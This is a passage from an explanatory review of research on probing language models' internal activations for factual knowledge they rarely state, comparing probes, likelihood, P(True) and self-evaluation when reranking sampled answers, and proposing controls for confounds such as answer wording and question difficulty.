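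Likelihood can almost never rank the added answer above every wrong answer in the set, because the model would almost certainly have sampled an answer that likely. For example, if the most likely wrong answer has a probability of 1%, an answer with a higher probability would be missing from 1,000 samples less than once in 20,000 times. In the experiment, adding the reference answer never raised the average K* for likelihood, and lowered it in 7 of the 12 combinations. K* can fall on a question where likelihood ranks all the sampled correct wordings above the wrong answers but ranks the added wording below one of them.

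The probe's score isn't tied to sampling in this way, and its average K* rose in all 12 combinations. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 samples. Gekhman and colleagues then found that 7.2% of questions met three conditions: no sample was correct in any wording, the reference answer's likelihood was below 0.01, and K* was 1.

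The likelihood condition can't account for much of the drop from 9% to 7.2%, since an answer with a probability above 1% would rarely be missing from 1,000 samples. The drop more likely comes from questions where the model had given the correct answer in another wording, as it did with "Volvo". So 7.2% is the better figure for facts the model never stated in any wording.

The probe ranked the right answer first for about 13% of the questions with no correct sample (7.2% out of 56%). For the other 87%, it ranked at least one wrong answer higher. But 13% is still far above chance. The three models gave about 315,000 different answers to the spouse questions, or more than 200 per question, and ranking 200 candidates at random would put the added answer first only 0.5% of the time. Something in the activations therefore distinguishes some of these right answers from the wrong ones, although that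 alone doesn't prove that the model knew them.

### Where the accuracy goes

Gekhman and colleagues also measured how often each method would return a correct answer. The figures are percentages of questions.

| Method | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most common of 1,000 samples | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
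| Sample with the highest likelihood | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe, with the reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect selection from the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Using the probe to rerank 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Choosing the sample with the highest likelihood, without the probe, achieved a little under half of that gain, reaching 22.3%.

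Perfect selection returns a correct answer whenever the samples include one, so its accuracy of 44.3% equals the coverage. The 20.6-point gap between 23.7% and 44.3% is the loss from ranking, which consists of questions where the model sampled a correct answer but the probe ranked a wrong one higher.

The 8.3-point gap between 23.7% and 32.0% is a different loss. The probe is the same and only the candidate set has changed, so the gap comes from questions where the probe would have picked the reference answer if the model had proposed it. Better sampling could recover this accuracy without a better scorer.

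Once the reference answer is in every candidate set, perfect selection would score 100%, so 44.3% is not the ceiling for the 32.0% in the row above it. The samples contained no correct answer for 55.7% of questions, and adding the reference answer recovered at most 8.3 points of that. For the remaining 47% or so, the experiment can't distinguish between the model not holding the fact and this probe being unable to detect it.

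Poor ranking loses more than twice as many points as the absence of candidates that the probe would have recognised. But Gekhman and colleagues point out that some of the correct samples may have been guesses. In 1,000 attempts, a model with only a vague idea of the answer could name the right record label by luck. A scorer that relies on the model's knowledge couldn't be expected to pick out that answer, so the 20.6 points probably overstate what a better probe could gain.

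#### Why Gemma gained the least

Gemma had by far the largest gap in K, at 57%, but the probe improved its accuracy by just 1.0 point over greedy decoding. Adding the reference answer raised accuracy by another 3.9 points, compared with 9.1 for Llama and 11.9 for Mistral. So a large amount of hidden knowledge, as K measures it, doesn't guarantee much practical benefit.

One reason is that K counts all the pairs, while reranking depends only on which answer comes first. Gekhman and colleagues give an example with two correct answers, c1 and c2, and three wrong ones, w1, w2 and w3. One model ranks them c1, w1, w2, w3, c2 and another ranks them w1, c1, c2, w2, w3. The first model gets three of the six pairs right and the second gets four, so the second has the higher K, but reranking returns a correct answer from the first and a wrong one from the second. Gekhman and colleagues argue that K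 should count every wording because people also use models to check answers, and a model used this way should recognise a correct answer however it is phrased.

They also derive a formula that connects K to the success of reranking. If each sample is correct with probability p, and i of the n samples are correct, then

P(success) = Σᵢ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ × [1 − (1 − Kⁿ⁻ⁱ)ⁱ]

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i samples are correct. The first part is the probability of getting exactly i correct samples. In the second part, Kⁿ⁻ⁱ stands for the chance that one correct answer beats all n − i wrong ones, so the bracket gives the chance that at least one correct answer does.

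The formula shows that a higher K helps, but it predicts accuracy poorly because it treats each comparison as independent. A correct answer with a high score is likely to beat all the wrong answers, and one with a low score is likely to lose to many of them. In the normal-curve example from the previous section, the correct answer beat a single wrong answer 92% of the time and beat all of 100 wrong answers 32% of the time. The formula would put the second figure at 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%.

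### One wording, one judge and small models

The full definition of K averages over every way of phrasing a question. To reduce computation, Gekhman and colleagues used only the dataset's wording, with an instruction they hadn't tried to optimise. The finding that a model almost never gives an answer therefore applies only to that phrasing, and the model might answer correctly if asked another way.

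K* is also sensitive to labelling errors. When a question has hundreds of candidates, one wrong label can change K* from 1 to 0 or the reverse. For example, if the judge rejects an unusual but correct wording that the probe ranks first, the probe appears to have failed. K changes much less because one candidate affects only a small share of the pairs, so the researchers made K their main measure. They also didn't test related facts, such as whether a model that names Paris as the capital of France knows that Paris is in France.

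The main experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, with 200 samples per question, the probe again beat every external scorer on all four kinds of fact. The average gap in K was 12.5%, close to the 14% for Llama, a model a quarter of the size, and far below the 57% for Gemma. Four models from four families can't show whether the gap shrinks with scale. The Qwen test also gives weaker evidence about answers a model almost never gives, because an answer missing from 200 samples could still have a probability of up to about 1.5%.

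Newer studies cover much larger models but use less demanding tests. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the text that came before it in the source. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they answered without reasoning first.

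The closest parallel to the reference-answer test is Calderon and colleagues' comparison of direct and reverse questions. A model might be able to say where Oasis played its first gig, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They found that models answered reverse questions less well than direct ones, yet were no worse at picking the right answer from four options. Picking from four options is much easier than picking from more than 200. They also counted a fact as recalled only if the model was right more than half the time on each of four questions about it, which is a much stricter standard than naming the answer once in 1,000 attempts. The model would probably produce many of the facts it failed to recall if it were sampled a modest number of times.

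In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (October 2026), Sok, Yeom and colleagues tested recognition without a probe in 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They started the model's reply with the first token of either the correct answer or a wrong answer of the same type that the model had considered about equally probable. The models continued the correct start more confidently, even when it was not among their own top candidates. Matching the probabilities rules out the simplest explanation, that the models just preferred the more likely opening. Without the reference answer to supply the first token, searching over possible first letters gained little because the models still preferred their own wrong start.

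## Does a high score for an inserted answer show that the model knew it?

Gekhman and colleagues took questions for which all of a model's sampled answers were wrong and inserted the right answer among them. Their probe ranked it first on about 13% of these questions, and they treat these as facts that the model knows perfectly. That follows only if an answer the model did not know would have come first much less often. An unknown answer could come first by chance, or because it differs from the sampled answers in some way other than being correct.

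### How often luck would put it first

If a question has m distinct wrong answers and a scorer orders the candidates at random, the inserted answer comes first with probability 1/(m + 1).

The previous section used a round figure of 200 candidates for each spouse question. Gekhman and colleagues' appendix gives a closer estimate: 311,324 wrong answers to 1,270 test questions, or about 245 each. With that many candidates, chance would rank the inserted answer first 0.4% of the time. The count must leave out repeats, because 1,000 samples for each of 1,270 questions would be 1.27 million answers. As a share of all questions, including those where the model did sample the reference answer, chance would rank an inserted answer first in about 0.3%, compared with 9% for the probe.

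The chance rate can be higher than an average of 245 wrong answers suggests if some questions have far fewer than others. The chance rate for a whole dataset is the average of 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of wrong answers to a question, so it depends mostly on the questions with the fewest wrong answers. If half the questions had 10 wrong answers and half had 480, the average would still be 245, but the inserted answer would rank first by chance 4.6% of the time.

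The numbers did vary. The bus question from the first section had only four distinct wrong answers, so a random ordering would put "Volvo Buses" above all of them one time in five. Three of the four were versions of "BMW". If a scorer gives similar names similar scores, there were effectively only two wrong answers, BMW and Stellantis, and the chance rises to one in three.

Luck could explain the whole 13% only if the candidate sets behaved as if they held about seven wrong answers each. This would happen if, for example, a quarter of the questions had only one distinct wrong answer in 1,000 samples. That is hard to believe for the spouse questions. For manufacturers and record labels, where there are fewer names to choose from, a chance rate of several percent is possible. But the model probably guesses widely on questions with no correct sample, which would make their candidate sets larger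 than average. Luck therefore probably explains only a small part of the result. Anyone with the original data could get an exact figure by averaging 1/(m + 1) over these questions.

### Other ways to come first

Real scorers don't order answers at random, and some of their preferences could favour an inserted answer that the model doesn't know.

The probe may score the inserted answer highly because of its form. The wrong candidates are whatever the model wrote, while the inserted answer is the name used in the database Wikidata, which is tidy and complete and can be more specific, such as "Volvo Buses" rather than "Volvo". The probe could have learned to score such names higher from its training data. Every correct example was a greedy answer that matched the database's wording exactly, and every wrong example was sampled at a temperature of 2, which tends to produce odd text. A probe that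 had learned only to detect database-style names could not distinguish "Volvo Buses" from "BMW", but it could rank both above the untidy candidates. If only 20 of 245 wrong answers were equally tidy, the inserted answer's chance of ranking first would rise from 0.4% to nearly 5%.

The scorer may also respond to how plausible an answer is regardless of the question. Some names appear in texts about marriages far more often than others, and a probe could give those names high scores for every question about a spouse.

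The probe may instead detect only that the sampled answers are wrong. Someone who is sure that three of the four people on a list did not direct a film can pick the fourth without having heard of that person. Gekhman and colleagues point out that knowing an answer is wrong does not guarantee knowing the right one. In the bus example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score just under 0.5 and every wrong answer a very low one. This could be recognition with a badly placed cut-off, or elimination if unfamiliar answers get a middling score by default.

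The probe's training counts against elimination, because the correct examples were the model's most probable answers and the wrong ones were mostly improbable. A probe that relied on probability would therefore give an improbable inserted answer a low score, so the right answers that ranked first did so despite any such bias.

### Inserting wrong answers for comparison

The most direct control is to insert wrong answers in the same way and count how often they rank first. A convenient wrong answer is the reference answer to another question of the same kind, such as someone else's spouse. Across the dataset, right and wrong insertions would then have the same form and general plausibility, and an elimination-only scorer would rank them first equally often.

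However, the spouse of an unrelated person may be too easy to reject as a wrong answer. If the question is about a Finnish novelist, a scorer could rule out a Brazilian footballer without knowing whom the novelist married. The inserted wrong answers should therefore match the right one in nationality and period, and the model should assign all of them, including the right one, similarly low probabilities.

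Let r be the share of questions on which an inserted right answer comes first, and w the share for an inserted wrong answer. Suppose that the scorer always ranks a recognised answer first, and that a right answer it does not recognise comes first as often as a wrong one. The share of right answers that it really recognises is then

(r − w) / (1 − w)

With r at 12.9% and w at 0.4%, the recognised share is 12.5%, nearly all of r. If w were 5%, the share would fall to 8.3%, and if w were 10%, to 3.2%. As a share of all questions, the reported 7.2% would become 7.0%, 4.6% and 1.8% for these three values of w.

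Gekhman and colleagues do not report this control. The experiment by Sok and colleagues in the previous section comes close, since it compared right and wrong openings to which the model assigned about equal probability. But it measured how confidently the model continued each opening, not how a probe ranked whole answers.

| Alternative explanation | Control | Result if the explanation is right | In Gekhman and colleagues' study? |
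|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | Average 1/(m + 1) over the questions | Close to 13% | Counts published, average not reported |
| Database wording, or elimination | Insert equally improbable wrong answers in the same form | They come first as often as right ones | Not reported |
| Plausibility regardless of the question | Remove the question or swap in another | The right answer still comes first | Not reported |
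| Clues in the visible text | Train a classifier on the text alone | It does as well as the probe | Yes, with limited features |
| The output probabilities already contain the signal | Compare with the model's own yes/no margin | The margin ranks as well as the probe | Yes, through P(True) |

The text-only control used classifiers based on either the words of the question and answer or an average of the model's input embeddings, which represent each token before any layer has processed it. On test pairs with one right and one wrong answer per question, six such classifiers scored between 49% and 51%, compared with 64% for a probe on the activations. The control was meant to check whether the probe had memorised useful facts during training, and the result convincingly rules this out. It also makes it unlikely that a crude difference in vocabulary explains the probe's score. But neither set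 of features directly measures how specific an answer is or whether it looks like a database entry, and a probe on the activations might detect both.

#### What happens without the question

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, published in September 2026, shows why removing the question is worthwhile. Its main task gives the model several premises and a candidate conclusion, then asks whether the conclusion follows. Of the 1,200 conclusions, 600 are valid and 600 contain a single change in meaning that makes them invalid. The researchers measured each scorer by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

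A probe on Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, reached an AUC of 0.962 with the right premises. It still reached 0.828 with premises from another problem and 0.817 with none, so much of the signal came from the conclusion alone. When the invalid conclusion was made by negation, the probe hardly needed the premises, reaching 0.933 without them. When the invalid conclusion was a grammatical sentence made by swapping two roles, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises but only 0.592 without them.

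Those figures support both sides. A probe can appear to judge a claim against its premises while mostly judging how natural the claim sounds, but the premises still have a large effect where plausibility doesn't help. Names of spouses might be more like the role swaps than the negations, since one name is rarely more natural than another. Without the control on factual questions, that is only a guess.

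The researchers also built a task in which an answer's plausibility could not help the probe. An ant moves around a grid, and the candidate answer gives its final position. Every false position was the true end of another path of the same length. A probe that saw only the position scored exactly 0.500. On paths of four to six moves, which the model could not follow, a probe with access to the whole problem reached only 0.581. A well-controlled probe therefore does not always indicate knowledge.

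### When the model's own output is enough

On the logic task, Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" to all 1,200 conclusions. Its accuracy was 50%, which suggests it could not tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. Yet a probe trained on 29 logical structures and tested on a thirtieth reached an AUC of 0.964, which looks like evidence of hidden knowledge.

The researchers examined the yes/no margin, which is the model's logit for "YES" minus its logit for "NO". The model answers "YES" whenever the margin is above zero. The margin was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUC 0.887), but it was above zero for every conclusion, so the model answered "YES" every time. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the cut-off from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on structures not used to choose the cut-off. Setting the cut-off at the median margin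 worked equally well, and this needs no labels if half the conclusions are known to be valid.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt also raised accuracy to 81%. The examples brought the average margin almost exactly to zero but changed the order of the conclusions much less, so they mainly corrected the model's bias towards "YES".

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
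| Accuracy of the margin with one fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8-billion-parameter model gave worse written answers than the 4-billion-parameter model, mainly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO". In the larger models, the probe's lead over the margin was tiny but sometimes useful. On the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model judged wrongly, the probe was right 63% of the time.

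A misplaced cut-off can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' results in the same way. K and K* depend only on the order of the answers, and moving a cut-off doesn't change that order. The probe also ranked the answers better than P(True) did, and P(True) puts them in the same order as the margin.

But their version of P(True) may have been weaker than necessary. The model had to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. In the logic study, prompts with arbitrary letters as labels sometimes reversed the larger models' rankings, and one set-up gave the 4-billion-parameter model an AUC of 0.03. P(True) did not fail that badly on the factual questions, since it was the best of the three external scorers in every case, but using "yes" and "no" as labels might have closed part of the gap. P(True)'s scores also bunched near the top, and K* counted a tie for first place as a failure even when the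 right answer was among those tied, as with "Volvo Buses".

### Clues in the text of an answer

The same study tested free generation, where the model writes its own conclusion and a probe predicts whether it is right. Ten simple features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probe. For the 4-billion-parameter model, with two other language models judging correctness, the text features reached an AUC of 0.947 and the probe reached 0.818. The models tended to fail by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which a scorer could spot without access to their activations.

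*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found something similar when choosing among finished answers. Kirin used Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same layers four times. The study sampled four answers to each of a set of synthetic logic questions and kept the 39 held-out questions that had both right and wrong answers. A probe picked a right answer for 34 of these questions, while random choice would be expected to do so for 23. A selector that used only features such as length and whether the answer had a final line picked a right answer for 35.

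In most of the 39 candidate sets, a program could not extract a final choice from one of the answers, and in 26 sets, avoiding that answer guaranteed a right pick. When Kirin resampled until all four answers were readable, the probe picked correctly on 27 of 32 questions and the text-based selector on 24. With so few questions, the difference could easily be chance.

These results matter less for inserted names than for long solutions, because a name has no final line to leave out and no argument to cut short. Gekhman and colleagues found a few sampled answers that included an explanation, which inserted answers never do, but they checked that these answers did not affect their findings.

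In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) showed that false statements can be easier to detect when researchers write them. They reproduced a well-known truth probe from 2023, whose test data contained statements such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". On those statements, the probe for Llama 2-7B was right 83% of the time. They then replaced the false statements with ones that the model found about as likely as the true ones, and accuracy fell to between 74% and 77%.

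Finally, they used the model's own answers to trivia questions. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in about half of ten attempts, so recognising an easy question gave the probe no advantage. The probe's accuracy fell to 59% at the best layer, and moving the cut-off did not help. The result was almost the same for an even older model, OPT-6.7B.

The 59% is not far from the 64% that Gekhman and colleagues' probe reached on balanced pairs from a much newer and larger model. Probes on realistic answers seem to pick up a real but modest signal about correctness, which fits with the probe ranking the inserted answer first on only 13% of the questions with no correct sample. The modest size of the effect makes the missing control more important, because even a modest preference for well-formed names could produce a noticeable part of it.

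### How much the within-question comparison rules out

Gekhman and colleagues have a good reply to many criticisms of truth probes because K compares only answers to the same question. A probe therefore gains nothing by detecting that the model is unsure or that the topic is obscure.

Comparing answers to the same question does not remove clues in the answers themselves, as another of Kirin's tests shows. The probe read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated any answer. Given one right and one wrong attempt at the same question, it scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. The difficulty of the question cannot explain this result, but a simple classifier that used only the words of the question and the same 48 tokens reached 75%. Both did well mainly on pairs where the wrong attempt went on to state its answer sooner, so they may have detected signs of haste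 in the wording.

Comparing answers within a question does not rule out that a database answer looks different from a sampled one. Testing this requires inserting wrong answers too.

### Needing internal access and never being proposed

Gekhman and colleagues' results support two claims that are easy to confuse: reading some of a model's knowledge requires access to its activations, and a model can hold a fact but almost never propose it.

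The logic study weakens the case for internal access, because nearly everything the probe detected in the larger models was also in their output logits. Any user could read it there if the company exposed token probabilities. But on ant paths of two or three moves, which Qwen3-0.6B could partly follow, the gap between the probe and the margin was wider than on the logic task. The probe's AUC was 0.704 and the margin's was 0.587. Internal access may help most when a model has only partly worked something out or only half remembers it, which could also apply to questions about obscure spouses and record labels.

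None of this explains why the model never gave the right answer. In the logic task, the model always had both answers available, and changing one number was enough to make it give the other one. The bus question has no such number, so to make the model write "Volvo Buses", something would have to raise the probability of that name above that of every other candidate.

A model can also fail to propose a fact that its output probabilities reveal when someone asks about it. "Volvo Buses" tied for the highest P(True) score, so a user without access to the activations could have seen that the model gave a high rating to a name that appeared in none of its samples. If a better yes/no prompt ranked inserted answers as well as the probe does, the argument for internal access would be weaker, but researchers could then look for unproposed knowledge in commercial models whose activations they can't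 see.

If the probe ranked inserted wrong answers first nearly as often as inserted right ones, that would weaken the claim that models know facts they don't propose. Testing this would take little work, because the 1,000 samples per question already exist and the probe would only have to score a few more names for each question.

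## What changes when a model judges its own samples?

When a model supplies its own candidates, the wrong ones are answers it gave enough probability to produce, rather than a random selection of wrong answers. Orgad and colleagues asked the open-weight model Mistral-7B-Instruct 30 times which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. It answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the right answer, once. A wrong answer picked at random, such as Naples, would have been much easier to reject.

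The problem can affect P(True) and probes as well as likelihood scores, because they run on the same network that produced the answer. Whatever association made "Caerleon" probable could also raise the score they give it.

The effect on a scorer's reliability can be large. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are right and that a scorer accepts 90% of the right ones. If it also accepts 20% of the wrong ones, then 0.54/(0.54 + 0.08), or 87%, of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts 70% of the wrong ones, only 0.54/(0.54 + 0.28), or 66%, are right. A developer who measured the 20% rate on wrong answers from a dataset would expect 87% of accepted answers to be right, but could get 66% when the wrong answers came from the model.

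### Given options and sampled answers

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on both kinds of answer, using four language models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, mostly without chat training. On true/false questions made from the options in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, the largest model was well calibrated, meaning its probabilities matched how often the answers were correct, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

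The models then judged answers they had sampled themselves at a temperature of 1. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, school maths problems, short programs and guessing the last word of a passage. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, calibration became reasonably good, but the examples helped the models much less in separating right answers from wrong ones. The examples would therefore be more useful to someone deciding how far to trust an answer than to a system that only needs to pick the best candidate.

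Self-evaluation was still useful. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size.

Kadavath and colleagues suggest that sampled answers are harder to judge because they lie close to the model's own boundary between valid and invalid, or because the model is overconfident about its own work. One of their experiments casts some doubt on the overconfidence explanation. Models of each size judged samples from models of every other size, and samples from smaller models were easier for all of them to judge. A small model could thus sort its own answers more easily than those of the 52-billion-parameter model. If overconfidence in its own answers were the main difficulty, it should have done worse on them. The quality of the mistakes seems to matter more than which model made them, at least among models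 with the same design and training.

### Showing a model its other samples

Kadavath and colleagues found that listing five of the model's samples in the prompt significantly improved self-evaluation on the short-answer tasks, but helped less on programs and maths solutions.

A likely reason is that the samples show how often the model gives each answer. The example prompt about the third US president lists "Thomas Jefferson" twice among the five ideas. Repetition is good evidence when the common answer tends to be right, but it could count against a right answer that the model rarely gives. In the Welsh example, "Blaenavon" would appear next to four copies of "Caerleon".

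Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, got mixed results from the same idea. They sampled four answers to each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, and measured how well the selected answer's score separated right selections from wrong ones. Showing the model the other candidates lowered the AUC from 0.738 to 0.688 for Google's PaLM 2 and raised it from 0.485 to 0.514, both close to chance, for OpenAI's GPT-3. It changed the accuracy of the selected answers by less than one percentage point. Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, they removed duplicate answers, so their prompt did not show how often the samples agreed. That could explain the different results, although the questions and models also differed.

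#### When every sample is wrong

Ren and colleagues also had the model choose among its samples by letter, as in a multiple-choice test. If all the samples are wrong, the model has to choose a wrong one, and it may give that letter a high probability because the other options look worse. With PaLM 2, the letter's probability barely separated correct selections from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.532. They then added "None of the above" to the options and treated a high probability for it as a warning. The AUC rose to 0.726, while the accuracy of the selected answers stayed at about 58%.

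This result can hold alongside an earlier one that seems to conflict with it. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option in exam questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply because even their largest model chose that option too rarely. A model may almost never choose "none of the above" and still give it more probability when the other options are bad, and an AUC depends only on that difference.

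### Do models choose well among their own answers?

In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models are better at choosing among their answers than at producing them. They had 14 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, sample several answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. Each model then chose the best answer from a numbered list of its own samples. The researchers compared this choice with an answer picked at random from the same list.

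On average, letting a model choose among its own samples lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on school maths problems and by 1.0 point on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and made almost no difference on TruthfulQA. Only two of more than 50 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain, both on TriviaQA. Llama 2 70B rose from 53.2% to 56.4% and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 67.1% to 69.2%. The worst result was for Llama 2 7B, whose accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 37.1% to 20.2%.

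These averages may understate how well the models judged. The choice matters only when some samples are right and others are wrong, and a temperature below 1 makes the samples more alike. Suppose that all the samples are right on 60% of questions, all are wrong on 25%, and half are right on the remaining 15%. A random pick would be right 67.5% of the time and a perfect judge 75%. A judge that chose correctly on two thirds of the mixed questions would reach 70%, only 2.5 points better than a random pick. GPT-4 Turbo got 93.6% of the maths problems right with a random pick, so it could gain at most 6.4 points.

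In a further experiment, Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong samples for each TriviaQA question with right answers to other questions. The models then chose far more accurately than a random pick. They could therefore follow the instructions and choose from a list, and had failed earlier mainly because their own mistakes were hard to reject. But the replacements were very easy to reject, since the answer to another trivia question may be a date when the question at hand asks for a person.

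The stronger models tended to gain more from choosing, so the negative result may not hold for newer models. Prompting may also be a poor way to find out what a model's activations contain.

#### A probe that chooses among 30 samples

Orgad and colleagues used a truth probe for the same job. They trained it to predict whether greedy answers were correct, then used it to choose among 30 answers sampled at a temperature of 1. They also grouped the questions by the pattern of right and wrong answers in those samples. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the percentages of right answers were as follows.

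| Pattern in the 30 samples | Greedy decoding | Random sample | Most common answer | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 63 | 64 | 67 | 71 |
| Mostly right | 88 | 83 | 99 | 89 |
| One wrong answer at least half the time, right answer at least once | 11 | 15 | 0 | 53 |
| A right and a wrong answer about equally common | 32 | 45 | 50 | 78 |
| More than ten different answers, right answer at least once | 23 | 19 | 38 | 56 |
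| More than ten different answers, none right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probe helped most where the model had no preference for the right answer. The 53% it got right in the third row includes the Welsh question, where it picked the one sample of "Blaenavon" over 29 of "Caerleon". A majority vote always fails on such questions. But where the model was mostly right, the vote did better than the probe, at 99% against 89%. The probe scores each answer without counting how often it came up, so it can pick a right answer that is rare but can also reject one that is common. Over all questions, the probe beat the vote by four points.

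No choice of answer could help in the last row. Orgad and colleagues list this category in their discussion as one with large gains, but their full results show the gain in the row above.

With the base version of Mistral-7B, which has no chat training, the probe chose about as well as it did with the chat model but no longer beat greedy decoding. Its choices were right 62% of the time, compared with 63% for greedy decoding and 65% for a majority vote. A random sample was right 54% of the time, so the probe added eight points, compared with seven for the chat model. Its benefit over greedy decoding disappeared because sampling at a temperature of 1 hurt the base model's answers much more than the chat model's.

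### Preference for a model's own answers

In most comparisons of calibration, each model rates only its own answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show that this favours the more accurate model. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. If a model gives every answer a confidence q and gets a share a of them right, its Brier score is

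q² + a(1 − 2q)

If two models both assign a confidence of 0.9 to every answer, one that is right 80% of the time scores 0.17 and one that is right half the time scores 0.41.

Yang and colleagues propose three fairer comparisons. In one, two models each answer the question, and then both rate both answers. This shared pool can reveal a model's preference for its own answers, which they call self-preference bias. Suppose that two models give different wrong answers, and each rates its own answer 0.8 and the other's 0.3. If each model rated only its own answer, both would look overconfident. The shared pool shows that each can give a wrong answer a low rating when the other model wrote it.

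Such a preference doesn't require a model to recognise its own writing. Each answer is in the pool because one of the models gave it a high probability. A model that tends to rate probable answers highly will therefore favour its own, even if nothing in the text reveals which model wrote it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare a model's ratings of its own answers with its ratings of other models' answers that it gives the same probability.

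The shared pool often changed which model looked better calibrated. Yang and colleagues made 120 comparisons between larger and smaller models, or between the same model with more and less reasoning. In 21% of them, the shared pool reversed the original ranking when neither of the other two fairer methods of comparison did. The figure was 33% on TriviaQA and 46% on FreshQA, another set of factual questions. For factual knowledge, the choice of candidate answers can therefore determine which of two models seems to judge better.

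These isolated reversals were most common for self-consistency, which measures confidence by how often repeated samples agree. If this method rates an outside answer by how often the model's own samples match it, any answer the model never gives scores zero, even in a shared pool and however well the model would judge it when asked.

### Judging the answer or the question

To train P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the model to predict the label from the question, without any candidate answers. On new trivia questions, P(IK) separated those the 52-billion-parameter model usually got right from the rest with an AUC of 0.864.

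P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised it to 78%.

A high AUC could still come from learning which questions are hard for any model. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data, using questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the 650 questions that only it got right and 0.41 on the 826 that only the other got right. For the second model, the averages were 0.48 on its own questions and 0.41 on the other's. Each model's scores therefore contained a little information about that particular model.

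#### How a difficulty score can look like a truth probe

A probe that researchers train to judge answers can end up doing the same job as P(IK). Imagine 50 easy questions that a model answers correctly 90% of the time and 50 hard ones that it answers correctly 10% of the time. One sample per question gives, on average:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 45 | 5 |
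| Hard questions | 5 | 45 |

A score that is 1 for every answer to an easy question and 0 for every answer to a hard one has an AUC of 0.90 on these answers. There are 50 × 50 = 2,500 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer scores higher in 45 × 45 = 2,025 pairs, lower in 5 × 5 = 25, and the same in the other 450. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (2,025 + 225)/2,500.

That looks like an excellent truth probe, but it can't help choose an answer. All the candidates for a given question get the same score, so the AUC within each question is 0.50 and reranking is no better than picking at random. Gekhman and colleagues' measure K would be 0, because it counts ties as failures.

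Published AUCs often compare answers to different questions. Orgad and colleagues, for example, tested error detection on one greedy answer per question. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a probe on the answer tokens reached an AUC of 0.85, while a probe on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, reached 0.76. About three quarters of the answer-token probe's advantage over chance was therefore available before there was an answer to judge. The reranking results show that this probe also learned something about the answers themselves, which the AUC of 0.85 alone could not have shown.

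The reverse can happen too. In Ren and colleagues' tests, PaLM 2's letter scores selected answers almost as well as its separate yes/no judgements (58.3% accuracy against 59.1%), but they were far worse at separating right answers from wrong ones across questions (AUC 0.532 against 0.738). A letter score depends on the other options, so 0.6 on one question may mean something different from 0.6 on another. Ren and colleagues therefore used the letters to select an answer and the yes/no question to decide whether to trust it.

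#### Choosing the training data

The same table shows the risk of training a probe on a model's own samples. Most of the samples fall in two of the four cells, so a probe that learned only to detect easy questions would classify 90 of the 100 correctly. Only the other ten would train the probe to use the answer.

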